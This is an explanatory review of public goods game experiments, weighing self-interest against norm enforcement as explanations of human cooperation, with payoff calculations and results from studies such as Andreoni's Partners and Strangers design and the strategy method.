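# Self-interest and norm enforcement as explanations of cooperation in public goods games

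## The public goods game and two explanations of why people contribute

A public goods game is an experiment in which several people each decide how much of their own money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The game models a problem common to clean air and national defence, which everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for them. Free riding means taking a share of the pool after contributing nothing, or far less than the others.

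*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, describes a simple version of the game. Four undergraduates sit at a table with $5 each and, without talking, can put some of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver and provides $1.50 in total to the other three. Ledyard compared economic theory, which implied that no one would give anything, with a looser prediction from sociology and psychology that altruism, social norms or group feeling would lead people to give, perhaps the whole $5. Neither prediction fits the data, in which groups generally reach 40 to 60 percent of the best possible total.

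Two explanations of that result compete. On the self-interest account, players care only about their own material payoff, so any cooperation must come from repetition, reputation or error. On the norm enforcement account, many people follow a shared rule to contribute if others do, and they punish those who break it, even at a cost to themselves. This statement of the second account comes mainly from *Normative foundations of human cooperation*, in which the economists Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018) also warned that almost any behaviour can be attributed to a norm if nobody identifies the norm independently.

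### The payoffs

In the linear version of the game a token in the pool is worth the same however many are already there. Write n for the number of players, y for the tokens each one starts with, gᵢ for what player i gives, and a for what every group member receives from one token in the pool. Player i then earns

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The number a is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. The game is a social dilemma when a lies between 1/n and 1, because each token given then returns a tokens to the giver, which is less than one, and na tokens to the group as a whole, which is more than one. According to Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, the linear design is meant to ensure that giving nothing is always best for the individual while giving everything is always best for the group.

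In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each of four players 20 tokens and set the marginal per capita return (MPCR) at 0.4. Each token contributed leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and the other three players 1.2 tokens better off in total.

| Situation | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 20 + 0.4 × 0 | 20 each |
| All four give everything | 0 + 0.4 × 80 | 32 each |
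| Three give everything: the free rider | 20 + 0.4 × 60 | 44 |
| Three give everything: each contributor | 0 + 0.4 × 60 | 24 |

Giving all 20 tokens instead of none lowers a player's payoff by 12, whatever the others do. The payoff drops from 44 to 32 if the others all give everything, and from 20 to 8 if they give nothing.

### Why self-interested players should give nothing

A strategy is dominant if it does best whatever the others choose. Giving nothing is dominant in this game because each token a player gives lowers that player's payoff by 1 − a, or 0.6. A player who wants only tokens therefore doesn't need to guess what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker idea, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Because every player has a dominant strategy, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which all four keep all their tokens.

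Suppose the experimenter announces exactly ten rounds with the same four people. Game theorists' prediction stays the same, even though a free rider in round one has to face the others for nine more rounds. They reach it by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe as finding the best last move first, taking it as given, and then working back towards the start. Their definition is for games in which players know all the earlier moves. Players contribute simultaneously within a round, but the method still works because each round has only one equilibrium.

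No rounds follow round ten, so everyone contributes nothing in it, whatever happened earlier. A contribution in round nine therefore cannot affect what others give in round ten, so everyone contributes nothing in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Each player finishes with 200 tokens, compared with 320 if everyone had contributed fully in every round.

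Punishment looks more promising. Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players see what each of the others gave and can assign them punishment points. Each point takes away ten percent of the target's first-stage earnings. The first point costs the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

Suppose that in a single round all four players plan to give 20 and to assign one point to anybody who gives less. A player who gives nothing instead earns 44, loses 30 percent of that to the other players' three points, and ends with 30.8. That is less than the 32 from giving 20, so nobody gains by deviating, and the four plans form a Nash equilibrium. Since everybody gives 20, nobody has to pay to punish.

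The plans rest on a threat that self-interested players would not carry out. If someone gave nothing, the other three could make free riding unprofitable by spending one token each. But each of them would be holding 24 tokens and would get no return from spending one, so a self-interested player would keep it. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is optimal for every player from every point of the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. The only such equilibrium here has no punishment and no contributions, and backward induction gives the same result over ten announced rounds.

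That conclusion is specific to this design. Fehr and Gächter point to a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which players can ostracise those who fail to cooperate. Entirely selfish players in that model can keep up cooperation in every round but the last, because ostracism is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fehr and Gächter chose a sanction without that property, so that any punishment they saw would go against the punisher's material interest.

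### Four assumptions behind the zero

Game theory itself does not assume that players are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines it in terms of players' preferences, or utilities, and those can be about anything. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri works through an example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She uses a prisoner's dilemma, which is similar to a public goods game but has two players, who each either cooperate fully or not at all. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

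A narrowly self-interested player most prefers cheating a cooperator and least prefers being cheated, so defection is dominant. A pure altruist who believes the partner is selfish most prefers being cheated and least prefers cheating, so cooperation is dominant. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating third and being cheated last. This player has no dominant strategy and wants to do whatever the partner does. All three players face the same monetary payoffs and meet the same standard of rationality.

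The prediction that players contribute nothing in any of the ten rounds therefore depends on four assumptions. Players must care only about their own material payoff. They must reason correctly, including backwards from the last round. Both facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Everyone must also know which round is the last.

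A game that people play only once requires just the first two, because keeping all of one's tokens is the dominant strategy. Anyone who contributes in such a game therefore either wants something besides tokens or has not realized that contributing loses them. Expectations about the other players or about the future cannot explain the contribution.

Without the first assumption, people can have social preferences, which depend on other people's payoffs or intentions as well as one's own payoff. Examples include a dislike of unequal outcomes and a wish to return kindness for kindness. The norm enforcement account takes this approach.

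If we drop the second assumption instead, players may be entirely selfish and still contribute because they misunderstand the game. Their contributions should then shrink as they learn which choices earn them more. This is the simplest way to defend the self-interest explanation, since it adds no new motive.

The prediction that selfish players contribute nothing in any round depends on the common knowledge assumption. Suppose a selfish player in round nine suspects that the other three will give more if they see generosity. Giving all 20 tokens costs this player 12. If the others respond by contributing 30 extra tokens in total in round ten, the player gets 12 back, and if they contribute more than that, the player profits. So a selfish person can have good reason to contribute in the early rounds, provided that some of the others are not selfish, or that the person thinks they might not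 be. Fehr and Schurtenberger use this reasoning to explain why contributions are higher under partner matching, where the same people stay together for every round, than under stranger matching, where the experimenter regroups them after each round.

Backward induction requires a known last round. Without one, cooperation can be an equilibrium among entirely selfish players under suitable conditions. Fehr and Gächter saw this as the main ambiguity in an earlier experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in which people also paid to punish each other. The groups in that experiment were fixed, players could build reputations, and nobody knew how many periods remained, so selfish players might have gained from both cooperating and punishing.

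### What makes a rule a social norm

"Norm" is a loose word, and an explanation that leans on it needs a definition. Bicchieri's is demanding. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a sufficiently large number of people meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, on condition that (a) they believe enough other people follow it, and (b) they believe enough other people think they ought to follow it. For some people (b) works only with the further belief that those others may reward or punish them.

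Belief (a) is an empirical expectation and belief (b) is a normative one. A norm differs from a private principle because the preference for following it depends on both beliefs. A person would stop wanting to follow the rule if they came to believe that others were not following it or did not expect them to. This dependence also separates norm-following from benevolence. Bicchieri's benevolent player would rather be cheated than cheat, while the norm follower may well prefer to cheat than be cheated. She adds that benevolence should fade in large anonymous groups, where one person's action makes hardly any difference, but that norm-following should not.

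On this definition, a norm can exist without anybody obeying it. It exists when enough people hold the conditional preference, and people follow it when enough of them also think the conditions are met. Bicchieri takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby create a debt. Nobody was seen returning favours, but the rule that favours must be returned explains why they made repairs at night. The equivalent in a public goods game would be a group in which everyone accepts that people should contribute if others do, but nobody contributes because everyone expects the others not to. Low contributions alone are therefore not evidence that a norm is missing.

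Fehr and Schurtenberger define norms a little differently, as commonly known standards of behaviour based on widely shared views of how group members ought to act. They treat a norm as a property of the group and leave the motives for complying out of the definition. Individuals might comply because of fairness, reciprocity, guilt or self-image. For the public goods game, the two definitions have much the same implications, because the norm that Fehr and Schurtenberger propose is conditional.

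### The norm enforcement account

The proposed norm is that players should contribute at least as much as the others do on average. Under this norm, a player should give everything if everyone else does, but may cut back to match the others if they give less. A player who gives more when others give more is a conditional cooperator.

Fehr and Schurtenberger put the norm into a utility function. Let c* be the contribution that the norm requires, cᵢ what player i actually contributes and xᵢ the player's material payoff. Then

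uᵢ = xᵢ − γᵢ(cᵢ − c*)² if cᵢ is below c*, and uᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

The parameter γᵢ measures how much falling short of the norm bothers the player. When γᵢ = 0, the function describes the selfish player of the standard model.

With an MPCR of 0.4, each token held back saves a player 0.6. The discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall, so the best shortfall is 0.3/γᵢ tokens. Someone who expects the others to give 20 will give 17 if their γᵢ is 0.1, and nothing if it is 0.015 or less. When players can only give whole tokens, anyone with γᵢ above 0.6 follows the norm exactly. If all four players have γᵢ = 0.1 and start out expecting 20, they all give 17. They then expect 17 the next time and give 14, and contributions keep falling even though everyone cares about the norm.

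Fehr and Schurtenberger point out that a norm about how much to give cannot explain why anyone would pay to punish a person who gave less. They found little evidence for a second norm, that people ought to punish free riders, which could explain it. In one study they review, people neither rewarded those who punished free riders nor approved of them more than of those who did not punish. In another, the heaviest punishers paid to keep their punishing secret. The closest direct measurement of such a norm concerned the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants did not regard rejecting an unfair offer as something one ought to do. At the time of their review, nobody had run the same measurement for punishment in a public goods game.

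Their account therefore has two parts. The group provides a standard for contributions, and individuals are willing to punish because of social preferences, such as a dislike of inequality or a desire to pay back unkindness. "Enforcement" in the account's name refers to what people do and does not imply that they feel obliged to do it.

One experiment by the same two researchers suggests that cooperation depends heavily on enforcement. Groups of four played 15 periods, and in some treatments each member could state how much the others should contribute. The computer then showed everyone the average request. During the first three periods, requests were very high, with no statistically significant difference between groups that could punish and groups that could not. Stating a standard significantly raised contributions and kept them up in the groups that could punish. It had no effect on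 contributions in the other groups, so a shared view of what people ought to do was not enough to change behavior in a mixed population.

### Measuring the norm separately

If researchers infer a norm from the same behaviour it is meant to explain, no result could contradict their explanation. Fehr and Schurtenberger call the unconstrained version of their own approach irrefutable and therefore empty, and they describe several ways to measure norms independently of that behaviour.

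In one experiment, a bystander watched two people play a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to reduce their earnings, at one unit for every three taken away. When one player defected on a cooperator, 45.8 percent of bystanders punished the defector, and average spending on punishment was 3.4 units. When both players defected, 20.8 percent punished, and the average was 0.6. Bystanders punished almost no one when both players cooperated. Defecting is the same act in the first two cases, so the difference in punishment must come from what the other player did, as a conditional norm implies.

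Another method is to ask people to rate how socially appropriate an action is and pay them if their rating matches the most common answer. The ratings should peak at the behaviour a norm prescribes, or be flat if there is no norm. In a public goods game, participants rated full contribution as the most appropriate choice whatever the others had given, which is a stricter norm than matching the average. But they also rated low contributions as much more acceptable when the others had given little, so the norm is partly conditional.

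Neither method shows that the norm causes the contributions. People might judge contributions by the norm but contribute for a different reason. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, note that in some theories of social preferences, a player's fairness also depends on expecting fairness from others. Conditional giving alone is therefore not enough to tell whether people are following a norm or, say, returning kindness.

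### What would count for and against each account

Absolute levels of contribution are poor evidence for any explanation of why people contribute. Ledyard counted at least twelve design choices in even his simple experiment, from the sex of the participants to whether they sit face to face, and for each of them at least one researcher had found a significant effect on contributions. Comparisons that change one choice and hold the rest fixed are much better evidence.

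Some well-known patterns also fit both accounts. Contributions could start high and then fall because selfish players are confused at first and learn over time, or because conditional cooperators each give slightly less than they expect others to give. Higher contributions in fixed groups do not settle the question either, since a selfish player may contribute to gain the goodwill of others.

Costly punishment is harder to explain by self-interest, especially when the punisher cannot gain from it later, as in an announced last round or when the punisher will never meet the other person again. Fehr and Gächter ran one treatment in which no two participants met more than once, to rule out even a small chance of future benefit. If such punishment were a mistake, as a defender of self-interest can still argue, it should become rarer with practice, and there is no obvious reason why it should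 fall mostly on the lowest contributors.

The same test can be applied to contributions. If people give as much to a pool they share with computer programs, which have no use for the money, as to one they share with other people, then their giving to people probably comes more from misunderstanding than from any norm. That result would be a serious problem for the norm enforcement account, and more so if the players also matched what the programs gave.

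Evidence that contributions follow beliefs about others when the payoffs stay fixed would support that account. Fehr and Schurtenberger cite experiments that presented a prisoner's dilemma as either a "Community Game" or a "Stock Market Game". When both players moved at once and had to guess what the other would do, they typically cooperated considerably more in the "Community Game". The name's effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. A self-interested player who understood the game would have defected under either name, and a player with a fixed taste for giving would have had no reason to respond to the order of moves.

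The norm enforcement account would be weakened if measured norms turned out flat, or if players stopped punishing as soon as punishment could no longer raise their earnings. It already has trouble explaining why some players punish people who contributed as much as they did or more. Fehr and Schurtenberger accept that fairness and reciprocity, which explain the other main regularities they list, do not readily explain this behavior. They suggest spite, occasional error, and retaliation by cautious players who felt that others had punished them unfairly.

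## Ten rounds without punishment: contributions start high and fall

People who play a linear public goods game for several rounds start by giving about half of what they have and then give less and less. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) listed this fall among three findings that a decade of experiments had consistently reproduced. The other two were that people give a lot in one-round games, in line with Ledyard's 40 to 60 percent, and that groups come close to complete free riding after several rounds but seldom reach it.

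*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports a similar pattern in games with a known last round, with sizeable contributions early on and almost none near the end. Contributions also fall when the experimenter doesn't say how many rounds there will be, so the approach of a known last round can't fully explain the decline.

Experience with the game does not seem to stop people from giving either. Andreoni cites work by Isaac and Walker in which more than 80 percent of players, under some conditions, gave nothing in the tenth and final round. These players seemed to have learned that giving loses money. But when Isaac and Walker ran the game with people who had already taken part in a public goods experiment, contributions again started high and fell.

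### Partners and Strangers

Two explanations of the fall in contributions assume that players are self-interested, and Andreoni designed his experiment to separate them. The learning hypothesis is that players are confused at first and the confusion wears off, faster for some than for others. The strategies hypothesis is that players give early on to keep the others giving, then stop as the end approaches.

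He put economics students into groups of five, gave each of them 50 tokens a round and set the MPCR at 0.5. After each round the players saw only the group's total and their own earnings. Thirty players, the Partners, stayed in the same group for all ten rounds. Another 40, the Strangers, played in two sessions of 20, and a computer shuffled them into new groups after every round.

Only Partners can profit from encouraging their groupmates to keep contributing. If contributions are strategic, Partners should therefore give more than Strangers at first, and both should give nothing in round ten.

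| Round | Partners: average given | Strangers: average given | Partners giving nothing | Strangers giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 22.9 | 26.6 | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 18.8 | 22.2 | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 33.3% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
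| 9 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 70.0% | 42.5% |

Strangers gave more than Partners in every round, the opposite of what the strategies hypothesis predicts. Andreoni reports that the difference is significant beyond the 0.01 level. But his test treats every contribution as independent, and people who react to the same group total for ten rounds affect each other's contributions. There were only six groups of Partners, so the evidence is weaker than the significance level suggests.

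The learning hypothesis does not easily explain the results of round ten. By then everybody had played equally often and nobody had anything left to gain from goodwill, yet 57.5 percent of Strangers still gave something, compared with 30 percent of Partners. Learning could explain this only if Partners learned much faster, which Andreoni thought most people would find hard to accept. This is possible, however, since a stable group may make it easier to see the effects of one's own choices. Andreoni also notes that nine Partners gave in the last round, an average of 19.4 tokens each. Five of them had given nothing in some earlier round, so he concludes that they knew about free riding and gave anyway.

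One detail in the table does support the strategic explanation. The share of Partners giving nothing rose from 40 to 70 percent in the last round, while the share of Strangers giving nothing rose only from 30 to 42.5 percent. Someone who had been giving to keep the others generous would stop in the last round. So some Partners were probably playing strategically, although strategy cannot explain why Partners gave less than Strangers all along.

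The name "Strangers" is also a little misleading, because with 20 people in groups of five, any two players could expect to share a group about twice in ten rounds, although they wouldn't know it. Andreoni judged that if a player's choices came back to affect them through these repeat meetings, the effect would be too unpredictable to matter.

### The surprise restart

In the second run, Andreoni told the players after round ten that they had finished ahead of schedule and would play ten more rounds. Partners stayed in the same groups, while the computer kept reassigning Strangers to new ones. He stopped the game after three of these extra rounds because he couldn't afford more.

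After the announcement, the Partners' contributions returned almost to their starting level, which should not happen if contributions fall because people learn that giving loses money. Their average in round eleven was only 0.2 tokens below their average in round one. Six of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round one, five gave more and four gave less, and over the three extra rounds their contributions stayed close to those of rounds one to three. Strangers' contributions also rose briefly, from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 by round thirteen.

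The fifteen Partners made up only three groups, which is a very small sample, but other researchers have since found the same rebound. The rebound is evidence against the simple learning hypothesis, because people who have just learned to keep their money have no reason to start giving it away again. Andreoni inferred that most players understand the incentives from the start.

The strategies hypothesis explains this rebound better than it explains the first ten rounds. Ten new rounds give a selfish player a new reason to build up goodwill, and only Partners can benefit from it. Andreoni raised the possibility that players had learned that keeping everything is best in a single round, but had not learned to reason backwards from the last one. In that case, it could be rational to give in round eleven after giving nothing in round ten. He doubted that more experience would make the rebound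 go away. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker, people played 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten periods each, with a new partner for each game, and they were still starting afresh in the last games.

He also suggested that contributions may fall because the group is trying and failing to establish a norm. People usually enforce norms by punishing those who break them, but here the only way to punish is to give less oneself. After a restart, Partners would naturally try again at the highest level they had reached, which was that of round one. Strangers have less power to enforce a norm, so they have less reason to try.

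### Later comparisons disagree

Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, ran the closest replication, with the same MPCR and number of rounds but groups of four. The Partners gave significantly more than the Strangers, which reversed the first half of Andreoni's result. As in Andreoni's experiment, contributions rebounded much more among Partners after the restart. Croson judged her results compatible with strategy but not with simple learning.

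Andreoni and Croson (2008) later compared all such experiments in *Partners versus Strangers*, counting results from different countries separately. Strangers gave more in four cases, Partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference. The evidence for Fehr and Schurtenberger's view that contributions are higher in fixed groups is therefore less consistent than it might seem, at least for games without punishment.

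Andreoni and Croson found Palfrey and Prisbrey's explanation the most convincing. Palfrey and Prisbrey gave each player a different cost of contributing and changed it at random every round, which let them estimate how much a player valued the act of giving itself. Partners and Strangers valued it equally, but the Strangers' choices were more erratic, and fewer of them fitted any consistent rule. If regrouping players mainly adds noise, small experiments could easily produce conflicting results about which condition leads to more giving.

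Selfish reputation-building may still matter among more experienced players. Andreoni and Croson note that people in other games learn to build reputations, but only after playing many repeated games from start to finish. They think it unlikely that people playing their first ten-round game have learned such a sophisticated strategy. This weakens the strategies hypothesis for the typical experiment, in which students play only one such game.

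### Is the restart selfish after all?

In *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, Burton-Chellew reproduced the rebound, then eliminated it by hiding contributions so that players could no longer influence their groupmates. If players are selfish, they give after a restart only to encourage the others, so the rebound should vanish when nobody can see what they give. He also found a rebound among people who knew their groupmates were computer programs, and attributed it to mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

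The invisibility result is strong evidence against altruists who simply like giving to the group, since they could go on giving unseen. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperators, who have little reason to expect more from others after a restart in which nobody's contribution can encourage anybody else. Andreoni's suggestion about norms also implies that the rebound should disappear, because people can't establish a standard by acts that nobody sees. The disappearance is therefore compatible with both self-interest and norm enforcement, and the result with computer programs is harder for the norm enforcement account to explain.

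*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) examines cooperation outside the laboratory, in 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone followed for up to five years. Each group, typically five people, was jointly responsible for a loan repaid monthly, and if the group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Repayment started high in each loan and declined from month to month. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled amount paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points from one payment to the next, then rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began.

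These people had been repaying loans together for years and had a lot of money at stake, so it is hard to believe they were still working out the rules. The rebounds also became larger with each new loan, though the declines that followed became faster too. Calculated self-interest doesn't fit well either. A borrower who plans to cheat does best to stop paying at once, but many groups paid most of a loan and then lost their credit anyway. In interviews, borrowers described fellow members as "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that the motivation to cooperate wears off and that a restart temporarily renews it.

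Their study does not directly answer Burton-Chellew, however, because staff reminded the borrowers of their responsibilities before each restart with a new loan. The game also differed, since a borrower can gain by paying if the payment makes the difference between full and incomplete repayment, while a player in a linear public goods game always loses by giving.

### The strategy method

Both readings of the restart depend on what people would do if they expected others to give. This is hard to measure in a repeated game, because each player reacts to the group and influences it at the same time. In 2001 the economists Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured it more cleanly with a technique called the strategy method.

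Players first state a contribution as usual. They then fill in a schedule of what they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1, 2 and so on, up to the full endowment. A random draw then selects one member of each group. The computer calculates the average the other members gave and makes the contribution that the selected player's schedule lists for that average. Any row could determine how much real money a player gives, so players have a reason to answer truthfully.

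A self-interested player who understands the game writes zero in every row. A perfect conditional cooperator copies the others' average into each row, and an imperfect one writes amounts that rise with the average but stay below it. Some people's contributions rise with the others' average up to a point and then fall. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) could not classify 10 percent of their participants.

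Conditional cooperation seems common well beyond the places where economists first measured it. A 2018 review by Thöni and Volk covered 18 studies of it, 16 of them from six Western countries. Weber, Schulz and colleagues therefore used the method with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (2023). Most participants in all four countries were conditional cooperators, and the schedules differed little between countries. Weber and colleagues also cite earlier work with similar results in Russia, Vietnam, Colombia and rural Ethiopia.

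British and American students gave more than Moroccan and Turkish students, and Weber and colleagues found that most of the gap arose because the British and American students expected others to give more. They asked each player what they expected the others to give on average, then used the corresponding row in that player's schedule to predict their contribution. Someone who expected 10 and had written 8 in the row for 10 should give 8. These predictions came close to actual contributions in all four countries.

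Because the game was anonymous and played only once, the influence of beliefs supports the norm enforcement account if players understand the game. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, dispute that they do, since a person who wrongly thinks that matching the others pays best would also fill in a schedule of contributions that rises with theirs.

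### How matching a little less than fully brings contributions down

Fischbacher and Gächter used these schedules to explain the decline. They measured each participant's schedule in one experiment. In another, they had the same people make ordinary contributions and state what they expected the others to give. They then used each person's schedule and stated belief to predict that person's contribution, and compared the prediction with what the person actually gave.

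Contributions might fall because free riders discourage everybody else, because people become more pessimistic about what others will give, or because conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect others to give. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* concludes that this slight undercutting drives the decline, not the mix of free riders and cooperators or changing beliefs. Almost everyone ends up free riding, even though most are not selfish.

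For example, suppose four players each give 10 tokens in round one. In every later round, each gives 80 percent of what the other three gave on average in the round before. They all give 8 tokens in round two, 6.4 in round three and 5.12 in round four. Each player's contribution in round t is 10 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹.

If the group also has a fifth player who never gives anything, each of the original four sees in round two that three of the others gave 10 and one gave nothing. The average is 7.5, so each of the four gives 80 percent of that, or 6. Their contributions fall by 40 percent each round instead of 20. The last column shows four players who match the average fully, also with a free rider in the group.

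| Round | Four players matching 80% | The same four plus a free rider | Four players matching 100% plus a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 2.16 | 4.22 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.30 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 0.78 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

(The numbers are contributions per conditional cooperator, and the free rider's zero is left out.)

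Nobody in the first group is selfish and nobody's attitude changes, but contributions nearly halve after three rounds of adjustment. Four players who fully matched each other's contributions, with no free rider among them, would stay at 10 forever. A single free rider makes full matchers' contributions fall, slightly faster than undercutting alone would. We therefore cannot identify the mechanism from the shape of the curve without separately measuring players' contribution schedules and beliefs.

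Self-interest may also explain the decline in contributions. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, attribute the decline in 237 games to confused players gradually learning what earns them more.

Contributions in Andreoni's experiment fell less overall than the 80 percent rule predicts. By round ten his Partners were giving 24 percent of what they had given in round one and his Strangers 48 percent, whereas players who follow the rule would be giving 13 percent. His subjects undercut each other less severely or less consistently than the rule assumes. The rule also underestimates the drop in the last round. The Partners gave an average of 13.7 tokens in round nine, so the rule predicts about 11 in round ten, but they gave 5.8. The rule is based only on the previous round's contributions and ignores which round is the last,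 so the extra drop seems to come from players who gave less because the game was ending.

The rule can't produce a restart effect either. Players who looked only at round ten would keep giving less in round eleven, but the Partners' contributions rose sharply. Conditional cooperators would do this only if the announcement made them expect the others to start over too. Beliefs therefore matter more in the rebound than Fischbacher and Gächter say they do in the decline.

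Brandts, Rott and Solà (2016), in *Not Just Like Starting Over*, tried to prevent the second decline. At the restart they gave some groups a detailed explanation of Fischbacher and Gächter's findings and advice on how to keep cooperation from decaying. Contributions rose and fell again, and the explanation and advice had no effect beyond that of restarting. The explanation should have helped if contributions fell only because people failed to notice where giving slightly less than others leads. The result makes more sense if many players want to give a little less than the others, or if they doubt that the others will follow the advice.

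## Playing with computers: how much contribution is misunderstanding

If people contribute even when no one else can benefit, their contributions are not evidence that they care about others or about a norm. This objection could undermine most of the evidence for conditional cooperation, because selfish players who misunderstand the game could behave the same way.

Mistakes are especially hard to spot in the linear game because the selfish prediction is zero and nobody can give less, so every error looks like cooperation. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, contrasted this with games whose selfish equilibrium lies in the middle of the range, where errors in both directions can cancel out. Behaviour in those games is much closer to the selfish prediction. When experimenters raise the MPCR above one, so that giving everything is also the most profitable choice, players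 still hold some tokens back, which kindness can hardly explain.

### Paying players by rank

Andreoni tried to remove every reason for giving except misunderstanding. He had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5, and a computer regrouped them after each round. Forty of them played the ordinary game. Another 40 earned points the same way but were paid by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest score to 65 cents for the lowest. A token in the pool lowers the giver's score and raises everyone else's, so it can never improve the giver's rank. Cooperation doesn't raise the group's earnings either, because five players who all give everything tie and get 80 cents each, the same as five who all give nothing.

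The last 40 players saw their ranks but received ordinary pay, which let Andreoni separate the effect of being paid by rank from the effect of knowing one's rank.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, ordinary game | 56.0% | 48.1% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Tokens given, ranks shown | 45.8% | 23.1% | 9.0% | 22.8% |
| Tokens given, pay by rank | 32.7% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
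| Players giving something, ordinary game | 80% | 75% | 55% | 72.3% |
| Players giving something, ranks shown | 90% | 65% | 35% | 56.8% |
| Players giving something, pay by rank | 65% | 20% | 7.5% | 25.5% |

Andreoni counted players as cooperating if they gave at least one token. When players were paid by rank, cooperation was 33 percent of its level in the ordinary game, and he attributed this to confusion. He attributed another 43 percent to kindness, based on the difference between these players and those who saw their ranks but were paid as usual. The remaining 23 percent disappeared when players were shown their ranks, which might have cleared up a misunderstanding or made them focus on winning. Confusion therefore accounts for between 33 and 57 percent of the cooperation in the ordinary game. Andreoni summarized the result as about half kindness and half confusion.

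The bounds are much wider if we count tokens instead of people. Players paid by rank gave 28 percent as much as ordinary players, and another 48 percent falls into the ambiguous category, so confusion could explain 28 to 77 percent of the tokens.

By Andreoni's count, confusion made up 81 percent of cooperation in round one but 14 percent in round ten. Kindness rose to 60 percent by round five and then fell unevenly, so he suspected that some players worked out the game, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others didn't respond. After the last round he asked everybody which choice would earn the most in two hypothetical situations, and two of the 40 ordinary players answered wrongly. Since 22 of the 40 had given something in round ten, at least 20 gave even though they could work out that it cost them money. This is good evidence against confusion late in the game, but it doesn't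 show what players understood at the start, because he asked the questions after ten rounds of practice.

### Replacing the other players

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had some participants play with computers instead of other people. Twenty students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. Another 32 each played with three computers and knew they were doing so. Before each decision, they learned how much the computers would contribute that round and were reminded that nothing they did could change it. Together, the three computers contributed as much as three people had on average in the same round of the human game.

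Players gave 52.8 percent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 percent when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban divided the second figure by the first and attributed 54 percent of giving in the ordinary game to confusion. Between rounds one and ten, contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent with computers but only from 62 to 51 percent with people, so a reduction in confusion could explain the whole decline in the ordinary game. An earlier version in which the computers gave the same amount every round produced very similar results, so players weren't simply copying a fall in the computers' contributions.

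Subtracting round by round, however, implies that social motives account for 16 percent of all tokens in round one and 37 percent in round ten, which would mean, implausibly, that people became far more generous during the game. It seems more likely that confusion lasted longer in the human game. Houser and Kurzban thought the incentives might be easier to see with computers, in which case their method underestimates confusion among people playing with people. Groups in the human game were also fixed, so some of the giving there may have been strategic.

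### Hiding the game

In 2013 Burton-Chellew and West went further and concealed the existence of the group. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes how players decide how many virtual coins to put into a "black box" that gives uncertain returns, when they are actually playing a public goods game with each other. Because they don't know they have groupmates, they can't contribute out of kindness to them or to follow a norm of contributing.

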